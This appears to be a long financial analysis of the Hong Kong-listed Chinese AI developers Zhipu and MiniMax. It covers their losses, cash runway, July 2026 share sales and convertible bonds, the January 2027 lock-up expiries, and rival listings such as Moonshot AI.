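|---|---|---|
| Its own in the first half (17.9% and 26.4%) | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
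| 45% | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 65% | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Zhipu's ARR was $1.8 billion in September, and the company expects it to reach $3 billion by the end of the year. If it does, and the margin and research budget stay as they were in the first half, Zhipu would be making a small operating profit. MiniMax's ARR, about $800 million in August, would have to grow fivefold for it to do the same.

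The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that research spending stays flat. If Zhipu's research budget doubled, it would need about $5.1 billion of revenue at the same margin. However, research spending has been growing more slowly than sales. Its ratio to revenue fell from 4.4 in 2025 to 2.2 at Zhipu, and from 3.2 to 2.5 at MiniMax.

The two companies' managers have said very little about when they expect to make a profit. According to Epoch AI, both companies say they do not plan to become profitable for the foreseeable future, while Anthropic projects a profit by 2028. In late May, China Daily asked MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, when the company could become profitable. He replied that the industry's main task was still to speed up development.

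"Delayed profit", a common explanation for the fall in the shares, must refer to a change in what investors could reasonably expect, since neither company missed a date it had set. MiniMax's adjusted loss barely moved between 2024 and 2025, from $244 million to $251 million, while its revenue more than doubled. Someone reading those accounts in March could imagine revenue catching up with costs in a few years. But MiniMax then lost more in six months than in all of 2025.

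The half-year accounts came out in the last week of August, after most of the fall, so they can't have caused it. But investors got a warning in July, when MiniMax asked them for more money.

### How long will the cash last?

The adjusted loss understates how fast both companies use cash, because they also pay in advance for computing and buy equipment. A better estimate comes from the change in their cash, excluding new funding. MiniMax began the year with $1,050 million, raised about $695 million from its listing and took out $98 million in new bank loans. It had $1,323 million left at the end of June, so it had used about $520 million in six months, compared with an adjusted loss of $293 million.

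| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of June | $1.32 billion | RMB3.99 billion |
| Cash used from January to June | ≈$520 million | ≈RMB4.2 billion |
| How long the June cash would last | ≈15 months | just under 6 months |
| New money in July | ≈$2.0 billion | over RMB25 billion |
| How long the cash would last with the July money | just over 3 years | ≈3½ years |

MiniMax's cash here includes financial investments. Zhipu's cash use includes some spending on acquisitions, which may not recur at the same rate.

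At the end of 2025, MiniMax appeared to have enough money for about four years. Six months later, even after the listing, it had enough for little more than one year. Zhipu needed its July placement (a sale of new shares to selected investors) much more urgently, although it could probably have borrowed more from its banks. Its bank loans had already tripled in six months to RMB2.2 billion. Suppliers were also helping to finance it by waiting for payment. At the end of June, it owed RMB1.43 billion in computing fees, twice as much as in December.

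The last row of the table is probably too optimistic for both companies. For example, MiniMax's new spending limit would let it buy three times as much cloud computing from Alibaba in the second half of the year as in the first.

### MiniMax's July share sale

MiniMax announced its fundraising on 10 July, one day after its first lock-ups ended. Hong Kong's listing rules generally bar a company from issuing new shares within six months of listing, so neither company could sell new shares at its high.

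MiniMax sold 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each, about 10% below the previous day's close, and raised HK$9.54 billion. It also issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. According to Securities Times' *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！* (2026), the company had already used 77% of the money from its listing that it had set aside for AI infrastructure and model development. Yang Bing, an analyst at the investment bank CICC, said the direct reason for the sale was that MiniMax had built up infrastructure faster than planned.

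A sale of new shares dilutes existing shareholders, so each owns a smaller percentage of the company. MiniMax's sale increased the number of shares from 313.6 million to 349.2 million, so an investor who had owned 1% now owned 0.9%. But the sale also added HK$9.5 billion to the company's cash. At the 9 July close of about HK$297, MiniMax was worth HK$93.3 billion. Adding the new cash and dividing by the new number of shares gives HK$294 a share, so by this calculation dilution cost existing shareholders about 1%.

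The shares fell 25% over the next two trading days, so dilution explains very little of the drop. Some of it probably came from selling by shareholders whose lock-up had just ended. Investors also learned from the sale that MiniMax needed far more money than it had raised in January, and would accept a fifth of the March share price to get it.

### How the convertible bonds work

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. MiniMax's bonds pay no interest, are due in 2027 and convert into shares at HK$335 each, 25% above the price in the share sale.

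An investor who buys HK$1 million of the bonds could convert them into about 2,985 shares. If the share price is HK$500 when the bonds fall due, those shares are worth HK$1.49 million, so the investor converts. At the 22 October price of HK$160.70, they would be worth only HK$480,000, and the investor would ask for the HK$1 million back instead. The investor gets the chance of a large gain in place of interest.

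The bonds are cheap for MiniMax if its shares do well, because full conversion would create only about 19.4 million new shares, or 5.6% more, and the company would never have to repay the money. If the share price stays below HK$335, MiniMax must repay HK$6.5 billion (about $830 million) in 2027. On 22 October, the share price was less than half that level. Repayment would cut the three years of cash in the table to about two and a half. A weak share price would therefore force MiniMax to repay the bonds when selling new shares to raise the money would dilute shareholders most.

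### Zhipu's placement and the Shanghai plans

Zhipu raised more money in July and gave up less of the company. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) put the total from its listing and placement at more than RMB30 billion. Subtracting the listing proceeds leaves over RMB25 billion for the placement. Zhipu's share count rose by about 20 million, or less than 5%, which implies a price of at least HK$1,400 a share, about three times the price on 22 October. The placement therefore greatly benefited Zhipu's existing shareholders at the expense of the investors who bought the new shares.

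Both companies also plan to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Zhipu announced on 1 June that it wanted to raise RMB15 billion there, according to TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*. It planned to spend RMB12 billion of that on computing clusters and its next generation of models, starting with GLM-6. MiniMax signed a listing guidance agreement on 29 May, which formally starts preparations for a mainland listing. Both listings were still in preparation in June.

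The fall has made both plans harder. To raise RMB15 billion, Zhipu would have had to issue about 1.6% more shares at its 22 June closing value, but would need to issue about 8% more at its October value. MiniMax was worth about RMB49 billion on 22 October, a quarter of the RMB200 billion it needs to qualify by size, so it would probably have to qualify on its technology instead.

Lee took the Shanghai plans as a sign that management expected to need much more capital than investors had assumed. The July sales, about a month later, support that reading.

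Other sources of money look limited. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, found that Chinese AI companies rely on share sales and bank loans, while large American technology companies increasingly sell bonds. Tian and Wright expect the Chinese state to invest mainly in chips rather than model developers. If they are right, how fast companies like Zhipu and MiniMax can expand depends on the stock market.

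### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

Rhodium Group also compared seven Chinese developers with OpenAI and Anthropic. It based each company's ARR on its latest available monthly revenue from AI models, which dated from between March and August 2026. The seven had a combined ARR of about $10.7 billion, while the two American companies had more than $100 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The ARR figures below are from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and the gross margins are from Bianews.

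| Company | ARR | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | – |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | – |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% |

The seventh Chinese company is Kuaishou, which runs a short-video app.

The comparison is rough, though none of its flaws is large enough to account for a tenfold gap. A figure from March is badly out of date by August in a market where Zhipu's ARR rose 60% in a month. The margins for Zhipu and MiniMax come from their half-year accounts, while those for Anthropic and DeepSeek are estimates. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment as revenue, while Anthropic counts all of it, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.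 Estimates for DeepSeek vary by a factor of two.

The gap in gross profit matters because training a competitive model costs a similar amount however many customers the developer has. On Rhodium's figures, Anthropic earns about $42 billion a year in gross profit to spend on research and other costs, while Zhipu earns less than $0.5 billion.

### Is the Chinese market the obstacle?

王 blames the low margins of Chinese developers on their customers. 王 points out that most businesses in China can use only domestic models. The developers therefore don't face Anthropic at home, but they still compete mainly on price. In 王's account, manufacturers and wholesalers use AI for weekly reports and data entry, which saves some office time but does little for their main business. Many of these companies find that an AI project costs more than it returns.

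Many Chinese customers also have little money to spend. 王 cites government-affiliated research showing that China's listed software companies together made only RMB690 million in profit on RMB298.8 billion in revenue in the first half of 2024. These companies should gain most from coding models. The figures are old, as 王 admits, and one bad half-year may not be typical.

MiniMax's accounts do not fit this argument well. Its revenue in mainland China grew more than fivefold in a year, to $45.7 million, while its revenue elsewhere roughly tripled, to $70.8 million. Customers in China may pay low prices, but they are buying much more than before.

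Open weights may be a bigger obstacle, at least for Zhipu. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* describes an Epoch AI study of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can offer the same model. Because Zhipu had published the weights, 12 competitors were selling the model a day after its release. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use of the model rose 17%.

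Zhipu has this problem in every country. A richer customer in California may be willing to pay more for GLM-5.3-Flash, but doesn't have to pay Zhipu. The study estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Developers can try to collect a share from the cloud companies that host their models. Moonshot is doing this with a licence that requires larger hosts to sign a commercial agreement. It is still unclear whether courts would enforce such terms.

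Chinese AI companies have long looked to foreign customers to make up for a poor home market. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) called overseas expansion their default strategy. MiniMax has sold abroad from the start, but its 18% margin suggests that this is not enough when customers come for the low prices.

The rapid growth in sales to businesses and developers is the better reply to 王. Zhipu says each yuan it spent on computing, including both training and serving customers, brought in about 14 times as much API revenue in the first half as a year earlier. API revenue rose 28-fold, so its computing bill only about doubled. A company that can keep increasing revenue that much faster than computing spending will eventually cover its costs, even with customers who pay little.

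王 expects the revenue gap with the American companies to widen, and it has widened in dollar terms. Anthropic added about $18 billion of annualised revenue between early May and September, ten times Zhipu's ARR. Zhipu is catching up in percentage terms, with its ARR growing about 80% between July and mid-September.

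## What happens when the lock-ups end in January 2027?

About 178 million Zhipu shares become free to sell from 8 January 2027, nearly three times the number that could trade in October. Up to about 150 million MiniMax shares may follow on 11 January, although the founder holds a large part of them. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the day its first lock-ups ended in July 2026, while MiniMax's fell 18%. Zhipu's January release looks more like MiniMax's July release than Zhipu's own July release in size and type of holder.

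### Who cannot sell, and until when

| Holder | Time from listing | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone investors | 6 months | Contract |
| Everyone who held Zhipu shares before the listing | 12 months | Mainland company law |
| Founders, executives and key researchers | 12 months, or 24 at a pre-commercial company | Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules |
| Certain specialist early investors | 6 months, or 12 at a pre-commercial company | Chapter 18C |
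| MiniMax's founding team | 12 months | Voluntary promise |

In an ordinary Hong Kong listing, a controlling shareholder may not sell any shares for the first six months, and may not sell enough to lose control during the next six. Chapter 18C is stricter because it admits companies with short track records.

The biggest difference between the two companies' lock-ups comes from mainland company law, which bars anyone who held shares before a public offering from selling them for a year after the listing. The law covers Zhipu, a mainland company, but not MiniMax, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. Many of MiniMax's early investors could therefore sell in July, while Zhipu's have to wait until January. The law also limits directors and senior managers to selling a quarter of their shares in a year.

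MiniMax's founders may not be free to sell in January 2027. 刘 reported that the founding team had voluntarily accepted a twelve-month lock-up, and HSBC also gave January 2027 as the date for executives. But MiniMax listed as a pre-commercial company, so the exchange's rule would bind its founders and key staff until January 2028 unless the exchange removes that label. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was high enough for it to seek the change. If the label stays, the voluntary lock-up matters mainly for employees the rule does not cover.

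### How many shares come free in January

Just after its listing, Knowledge Atlas Technology had 215.7 million H shares. It had sold 37.4 million of them in the offer, and earlier shareholders held the other 178.3 million. Their holding was 40% of the company until the July placement reduced it to about 38%. HSBC expected the same 40% to come out of lock-up from January, according to Yu and Vishnoi.

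HSBC described the holders as employees and others. The others probably include venture capital funds. A fund run by Legend Capital was Zhipu's largest listed shareholder in January 2026, with 8.65% of the company, although some of its shares may be unlisted.

第一财经's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026) dated the expiry to the end of January, while 李隽 (2026), in *千亿解禁压顶：MINIMAX创3个多月新低，智谱市值跌破8000亿*, expected the shares to be released in stages. The legal ban on selling ends on 8 January, but the limit on directors and managers will keep some shares off the market after that.

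Zhipu's 224.5 million unlisted shares still won't be tradable in Hong Kong when the lock-ups end. Zhipu would first have to convert them into H shares, which requires a filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the Hong Kong exchange's approval to list them. A Shanghai listing would give the holders another way to sell, but mainland law would bar them from selling for a year after the listing.

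At most, roughly 150 million MiniMax shares could become tradable in January 2027. The company had 313.6 million shares in early July 2026, of which about 16 million were already trading and about 146 million were released from lock-up that month. The founder, Yan Junjie, controls about 63 million of the remaining shares. Other executives, employees and perhaps some early investors hold the rest, nearly 90 million.

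Yan has also promised some of these shares to others. In July, he said he would give long-term employees shares equal to 4% of the company over four years and put another 1% into a fund for open-source developers, as 钛媒体's *同样解禁，智谱和MiniMax股价为何走出冰火两重天？* (2026) reported. The 4% is about 14 million shares. Employees who receive them may be more likely to sell than Yan, who needs his shares to keep control.

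### Zhipu's rise in July

On 8 July, Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors became free to sell 25.68 million shares, or 5.8% of the company. Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) valued that stake at HK$41.3 billion. Zhipu's share price fell almost 10% in early trading but closed up 13.35% at HK$1,825.

The evening before, holders of nearly 70% of the released shares had said they intended to keep them. These holders included JSC International Investment Fund, whose backers include Beijing government funds, and the asset managers WT and Optimas. Their statements did not create new lock-ups. 罗 (2026) reported in *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* that some of these investors also said they would sell in an orderly way if they later reduced their holdings.

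If all of them kept their word, only about 7.7 million shares were left that might reach the market quickly, less than half of the roughly 17 million already trading. 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) put the number of tradable shares after the release at 3.2 times its earlier level. That figure seems to leave out the over-allotment shares. With them included, the number rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level.

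Zhipu announced its placement the next day at HK$1,588 a share, 13% below the previous close. Its shares still rose another 11%, to HK$2,032. But on 10 July they fell 19% to HK$1,640, according to 金融界's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！后者市值较最高点已蒸发80%* (2026). After three days they were only 2% above their price on the eve of the expiry, so the first day's 13% rise gives a misleading idea of how well the market absorbed the shares.

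### MiniMax's fall in July

MiniMax's shares closed 18% lower on 9 July, the day their lock-up ended. They fell another 9.7% the next day and 17.1% on Monday 13 July, to HK$222.60, for a total loss of 39% over three sessions.

MiniMax's release of 146 million shares was about nine times the number that had traded before, while Zhipu's was about one and a half times. The holders also had different reasons to sell. Cornerstone investors held only a small part of MiniMax's release, and financial investors held more than a third, according to the investment bank CICC. A venture fund has to return money to its own investors within a set time, so a large profit on a listed share gives it a strong reason to sell.

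Over 80% of MiniMax's cornerstone and pre-listing shareholders, including Alibaba and miHoYo, had also said they would keep their shares. This helped MiniMax less than it helped Zhipu because so many MiniMax shares were not covered. If the 80% refers to the number of shares, the holders of up to 29 million shares had made no such promise. That is nearly twice the number that had traded before July.

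Very few of the shares released from lock-up seem to have been sold on the first day. Securities Times listed the five brokers with the largest net sales, led by Morgan Stanley with 2.5 million shares. Together they sold about 4.1 million more shares than they bought, less than 3% of the release. Those net sales were worth roughly HK$1.2 billion, while MiniMax's market value fell by about HK$20 billion that day. Other brokers may also have been net sellers, but buyers seem to have held off mainly because they feared further selling.

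MiniMax also had fewer potential buyers, because mainland investors could buy Zhipu's shares through Stock Connect but not MiniMax's. Companies with unequal voting rights, like MiniMax, must meet extra conditions to join the scheme:

- The company must have been listed for six months plus 20 trading days.
- Its average daily market value over the previous 183 days must be at least HK$20 billion.
- Total trading over the same period must come to at least HK$6 billion.

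MiniMax easily met the size condition but had not been listed for long enough. Analysts expected it to qualify on 6 August at the earliest, four weeks after the lock-up ended. Yuan Mei, research director at the data company Sullivan Jieli, told Securities Times that MiniMax was in a "liquidity vacuum". But mainland buying gives only limited protection. Zhipu's shares fell 28% on 17 July despite it.

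MiniMax's fundraising on 10 July then added to the supply of shares, and buyers of its convertible bonds may have added to the selling. Funds that buy convertible bonds often short the shares to limit their losses if the price falls. According to 金融界, the buyers of MiniMax's securities included multi-strategy funds, which commonly trade this way. If the buyers hedged half of the 19.4 million shares that the bonds could convert into, they would have sold 9.7 million shares, more than twice the net sales of the five brokers on 9 July.

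The effects of the lock-up expiry and the fundraising are hard to separate after the first day. Even if the expiry caused the entire three-day fall, it would account for about HK$44 billion ($5.6 billion), or less than 4% of the $150 billion the two companies lost in market value.

### Why the published percentages differ

Figures for MiniMax's July lock-up release range from 5% to 65% of its shares, mainly because they count different holders. The Standard counted only the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million shares, or 5.3%. Securities Times and 金融界 also counted early investors' shares, for totals of 146 million (46.4%) and 153 million (48.9%) respectively.

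李隽 gave 107 million shares, or 34.25%. That is below 146 million by about the size of Alibaba's stake after the listing, so it may not include Alibaba's shares.

CICC's figure of about 63% is based on a different total. If 146 million shares are 63%, the total is about 232 million, close to the number of Class A shares, the kind that trades in Hong Kong. HSBC probably got 65% by counting employees' shares, which 刘 reported were not part of the July release.

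For Zhipu, CICC's 11.6% and the more common 5.8% are both percentages for the same 25.68 million shares. CICC divides by the H shares alone, while the 5.8% figure also counts unlisted shares in the total.

### Why a known date can still move the price

Investors knew all these dates in January 2026. If they expected a lock-up expiry to push the price down, they should have sold before it, and the price should already have fallen by then.

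Between 22 June and the day before each company's lock-up expired, Zhipu's closing price fell 33% and MiniMax's fell 41%. The lock-ups explain only part of that decline. Analysts cited the coming release of shares, but also reports that Meta planned to sell spare computing capacity, and investors moving back into Tencent and Alibaba.

Investors also knew the date but not how many holders would sell. Suppose a share is worth HK$100 if most of the released holders keep their shares and HK$80 if many sell. If investors think both outcomes are equally likely, they pay HK$90 beforehand. The price then rises 11% if few holders sell and falls 11% if many do. This uncertainty could explain why Zhipu rose and MiniMax fell, even if the market had taken both dates into account.

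It can't explain why shares fall on average when lock-ups expire, which several studies have found. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, examined 1,948 lock-up agreements in the United States, typically lasting 180 days. In the three days around the expiry, the shares did about 1.5% worse than expected. Trading volume rose 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backing, and venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives. *The IPO Lock-Up Period* (2000), by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, found a fall of 1% to 3% and a similar increase in volume. It concluded that trading costs would prevent investors from profiting from the pattern.

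Between 2022 and 2025, Hong Kong technology shares fell by about 4% on average in the three months after a lock-up expired, according to 钛媒体's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026). This measure is less precise because much else can move a share price over three months. MiniMax's 39% fall in three sessions was far larger than any of these averages, so they help little in predicting how either share will behave in January.

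Limits on short selling are a good explanation for the average fall. In the spring, they kept many sceptics from betting against either share. When a lock-up ends, pessimists who already own shares can sell them, and others can borrow shares more easily to sell short. This effect should be weaker in January than in July, because both companies now have many more tradable shares.

A sale by an insider can also worry investors more than its size would justify, because they may reasonably wonder what the insider knows. In October, a company in the controlling shareholder's group at Bloks, a Hong Kong-listed toy maker, sold 1.56% of Bloks for about HK$251 million. 证券时报 reported that Bloks's shares then fell more than 20% in a morning, although its profit had grown 30% in the first half. A founder or senior manager who sold Zhipu shares in January could cause more alarm than a venture fund selling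 the same number.

### Manycore and the value of a promise

The end of lock-ups at Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou developer of 3D design software, is a more recent test than July. The company listed in Hong Kong in April 2026 at HK$7.62 a share. On 19 October, lock-ups ended on 1.599 billion of its shares, 92.64% of the company. The next day, its managers promised not to sell for twelve months, but the shares kept falling. By 22 October, they had fallen by more than half since the start of the month.

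The promise covered only the managers' own shares, and investors had at least as much reason to worry that other shareholders would sell. Manycore's shares traded below their offer price throughout October, so most of its cornerstone investors were losing money and had no profit to protect by waiting. Its revenue also grew only 1.5% in the first half. MiniMax and Zhipu are growing far faster than Manycore, and their January share releases are smaller relative to the size of the companies.

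A similar promise could do more for MiniMax in January, since insiders hold most of the shares due to be released. Yan's holding alone is more than 40% of the maximum release. At Zhipu, a promise from managers would not cover the venture funds, so investors would probably care more about statements from the largest early shareholders. The July promises came only a day or so before the lock-ups ended, and any in January could come just as late.

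Share transfers may give an earlier sign of selling. Before MiniMax's July expiry, several early shareholders moved shares into accounts at Morgan Stanley and other brokers. A shareholder can do this without intending to sell, but usually has to do it before selling on the exchange.

### How January compares with July

The next table compares each release with the shares that could already trade. The January figures assume that buyers in the July share sales are free to sell.

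| Release | Shares released | Part of the company | Tradable beforehand | Release compared with tradable shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, July 2026 | 25.7 million | 5.8% | ≈17 million | 1.5 times |
| MiniMax, July 2026 | ≈146 million | 46% | ≈16 million | 9 times |
| Zhipu, January 2027 | ≈178 million | 38% | ≈63 million | 2.8 times |
| MiniMax, January 2027 | up to ≈150 million | up to 43% | ≈198 million | up to 0.8 times |

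This time, the expiry is therefore a greater risk for Zhipu's shares than for MiniMax's. Zhipu's early investors can sell for the first time, and most of them probably still have large profits. At the 22 October price, the 178 million Zhipu shares were worth about HK$82 billion, twice the value of the July release despite the fall in the share price. MiniMax's 150 million shares were worth about HK$24 billion.

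Investors traded an average of 12.2 million Zhipu shares a day in the days after the listing, according to a January 2026 report by the analysts 崔世峰, 应瑛, 于芳博 and colleagues. At that rate, the January 2027 release equals about 15 days of trading. But the shares were much cheaper just after the listing, and a day's trading was worth only about HK$2 billion. If investors spend that same amount each day, the release equals about 42 days of trading at October's price.

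Trading just after a listing is often unusually heavy, so neither number is a forecast. Both also assume that every holder sells. If holders sold a fifth of the released shares and their sales made up a tenth of daily trading, they would need about 29 days at the January 2026 volume, or about 84 days if the daily value of trading stayed the same. That would put downward pressure on the price for weeks or months without necessarily causing a crash on the first day. Large holders can also sell blocks directly to funds, usually at a discount, which is faster but makes the sale obvious.

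### Could the release help the shares?

Some analysts see benefits in a larger supply of shares. The brokerage Huatai Securities argued before July that lock-up releases would gradually increase both companies' weights in the Hang Seng Tech Index, 第一财经 reported. The index gives a company more weight when more of its shares can trade, so funds that track the index would have to buy more of their shares.

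The extra buying would probably be small compared with the supply of shares released in January. Morgan Stanley's spring estimate implied that these funds would buy about $250 million of shares for each percentage point of index weight. If Zhipu's weight rose by one point, they would buy about HK$2 billion of its shares, just over 2% of the value of those released.

A larger float also lets big funds buy without pushing the price up so much, and lets short sellers act before a price climbs as far as Zhipu's did in June. Both should make the share price a better guide to what investors think the company is worth. That could help Zhipu in the long run, even if the price falls at first. The analysts cited by The Standard in July also expected the releases to have little effect on the wider Hong Kong market. The releases came at the start of what Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test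 Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, called a record wave of expiries, with $11.5 billion of shares becoming free to trade.

The months after July also suggest that a share's move on the day its lock-up expires is a poor guide to what follows. Zhipu rose 13% on the day and MiniMax collapsed, but from the day before each expiry to 22 October, Zhipu fell 71% and MiniMax fell 56%.

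## Which rivals are expected to list, and how does that weigh on the two shares?

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is the rival closest to joining MiniMax and Zhipu on the Hong Kong exchange. It reportedly filed there in September 2026 and wants to raise up to $5 billion in the first quarter of 2027, around the time the January lock-ups end. Five other Chinese developers may follow. These plans give investors a reason to pay less for the two existing shares, but most of the $150 billion loss in market value came before Moonshot filed. Moonshot's models have probably hurt Zhipu more than its listing plans have.

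### Who is preparing to list

Only Moonshot has reportedly filed a listing application. The other plans in the table come from press reports or founders' remarks published between January and October 2026.

| Company | Stage | Expected listing | Amount sought | Latest valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Confidential filing in September, according to the press | Hong Kong, first quarter of 2027 | Up to $5 billion | ≈$50 billion | ARR over $1 billion in August |
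| StepFun | About to file in June, according to the press | Hong Kong, no date | – | Up to $12 billion | Nearly RMB500 million in 2025 |
| Kling AI | Has chosen banks, according to the press | Hong Kong, 2027 at the earliest | At least $1 billion | – | – |
| 01.AI | Founder's stated plan | Hong Kong, 2027 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Market expectation only | First half of 2027 | – | – | ≈RMB475 million, January to July 2026 |
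| Baichuan | Founder says preparations may start in 2027 | – | – | – | – |

The Chinese business news outlet 晚点LatePost reported in an exclusive, *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, that Moonshot had confidentially submitted form A1, the formal application for a Hong Kong listing. Moonshot declined to comment. The exchange examines a confidential application before the public can read it, so Moonshot's accounts stay private until later in the process.

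On 6 October, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had completed its last private funding round. The listing date could still change (凤凰网, *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市*, 2026). Early talks with investors could start that month (Kitson, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, 2026). Moonshot has reportedly also considered a second listing in Shanghai, because it needs cash and Hong Kong has a long queue (Ruberry, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026). The Hong Kong exchange had 879 applications to process in the first nine months of 2026, and 118 companies listed (金融界, *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？*, 2026).

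StepFun's position is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 June that StepFun might file for a Hong Kong IPO that day, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), but 吕 still described it as preparing to list in August. StepFun, founded in 2023 by former Microsoft vice president Jiang Daxin, specialises in AI for cars, phones and robots. It expected revenue of about RMB1.2 billion for 2026, not much more than Zhipu's revenue for six months.

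Of the listings with a date, DeepSeek's is the least certain, since 晚点LatePost reported only that outsiders widely expect one. The company may also raise more than RMB80 billion (about $12 billion) privately, which would make a listing less urgent. Kling AI, Kuaishou's video business, would mostly compete with MiniMax, whose Hailuo also generates video.

### What a fund does when a third share arrives

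Suppose a fund manages HK$10 billion and keeps 2% of it, or HK$200 million, in Chinese model developers. While Zhipu and MiniMax are the only two on the market, it holds HK$100 million of each. If Moonshot then lists and the fund wants equal holdings in all three without raising its 2% allocation, each holding must be about HK$67 million. The fund would have to sell a third of its shares in each of Zhipu and MiniMax, even if its opinion of both companies hadn't changed.

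The effect is larger if the fund allocates its money in proportion to market value. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is about HK$392 billion, compared with HK$271 billion for MiniMax and Zhipu together on 22 October. Moonshot would then take 59% of the allocation, so the fund would sell 59% of its existing holdings.

The fund may also sell Zhipu as early as the autumn if it expects other funds to make the same switch in February and wants to sell before they do. A listing can therefore weigh on the two existing shares, and shrink their scarcity premium, months before investors have a third to buy.

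A real fund could pay for Moonshot shares by selling Alibaba or Tencent shares, without taking money out of Zhipu or MiniMax.

### How much money Moonshot would need

Moonshot's $5 billion is about HK$39 billion, more than four times what MiniMax and Zhipu together raised at listing. It is also slightly more than the HK$37.2 billion that, by 金融界's count, all 20 companies listing under Chapter 18C raised in the first nine months of 2026.

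At 22 October prices, the tradable shares of MiniMax and Zhipu were worth about HK$61 billion, so Moonshot's offer would be a big addition. The January lock-up expiries are larger still, at up to HK$106 billion, but holders can keep those shares, whereas investors have to pay for every share Moonshot sells.

Moonshot's float will probably be small at first. Moonshot became a mainland joint-stock company on 29 July, the same form as Zhipu. If that entity lists, mainland law will stop its earlier shareholders from selling for a year. Raising $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation would give new investors only about 9% of the company, and cornerstone investors may lock up part of that.

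Many of Zhipu's mainland shareholders couldn't switch to Moonshot immediately either. They buy through Stock Connect, which Zhipu joined five months after its listing. If Moonshot takes as long, they couldn't buy its shares through the scheme until the summer of 2027.

### The newcomer's accounts

A prospectus from Moonshot would also give investors a comparison for Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu kept 26% of its first-half revenue after direct costs, and investors can't easily tell whether that is high for a Chinese developer. Zhipu will look badly run if Moonshot reports 45%, and efficient if it reports 10%.

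Audited revenue would help too, because ARR is a loose measure. 晚点LatePost points out that companies use the term both for recurring subscription revenue and for all recent revenue scaled up to a year, and that neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has clearly explained which it means. Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm Huisheng International Capital, said in the 金融界 article that the important figure for Moonshot is gross profit after cloud costs, the cost of running the models and distributors' commissions.

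Moonshot's private valuation is higher relative to ARR than Zhipu's or MiniMax's market value. At $50 billion, it is about 50 times Moonshot's August ARR, or 25 times if ARR reaches the $2 billion that people close to the company think possible in December. On 22 October, Zhipu was worth about 15 times its September ARR and MiniMax about 9 times its August ARR. Zhipu will look cheap if public investors accept Moonshot's valuation, but if they don't, Moonshot will have to list for less and Zhipu's lower multiple will look about right.

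The $50 billion valuation may not hold. Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after a round in July. It sought $1 billion to $2 billion in that round and raised $3.5 billion. Huang attributes the rise partly to real improvement in the business and partly to investors rushing to buy before the listing. A private valuation also reflects only the views of investors who chose to buy, because sceptics cannot short the shares.

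### When a new listing helps the others

A successful listing can also bring new money to the whole group. If the fund in the example raises its allocation from 2% to 3% because the sector now seems too important to ignore, it can hold HK$300 million in the sector and buy HK$100 million of Moonshot without selling any Zhipu or MiniMax. Banks also have more reason to assign analysts to a larger group of shares, and funds can invest in the sector without depending on one or two companies.

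This may have happened in January, when MiniMax listed one day after Zhipu and gave Zhipu's investors an obvious alternative. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day, yet Zhipu's also rose, from about HK$131 to at least HK$190 within a month. The example is encouraging for shareholders, but both companies were then newly listed, with hardly any tradable shares. Moonshot, by contrast, would list after a year in which most buyers of the first two lost money.

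Huang expects the scarcity premium, which investors have paid for any listed model developer, to survive only for those with customers around the world and a real chance of lasting profit. If investors put only Zhipu or only MiniMax in that group, a good Moonshot listing might help that company and do little for the other.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed for US listings by August, as 吕 noted. Anthropic listed on 19 November and sold about $81 billion of shares, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The amount raised was more than twice the combined value of MiniMax and Zhipu on 22 October. An OpenAI offering would need many of the same buyers.

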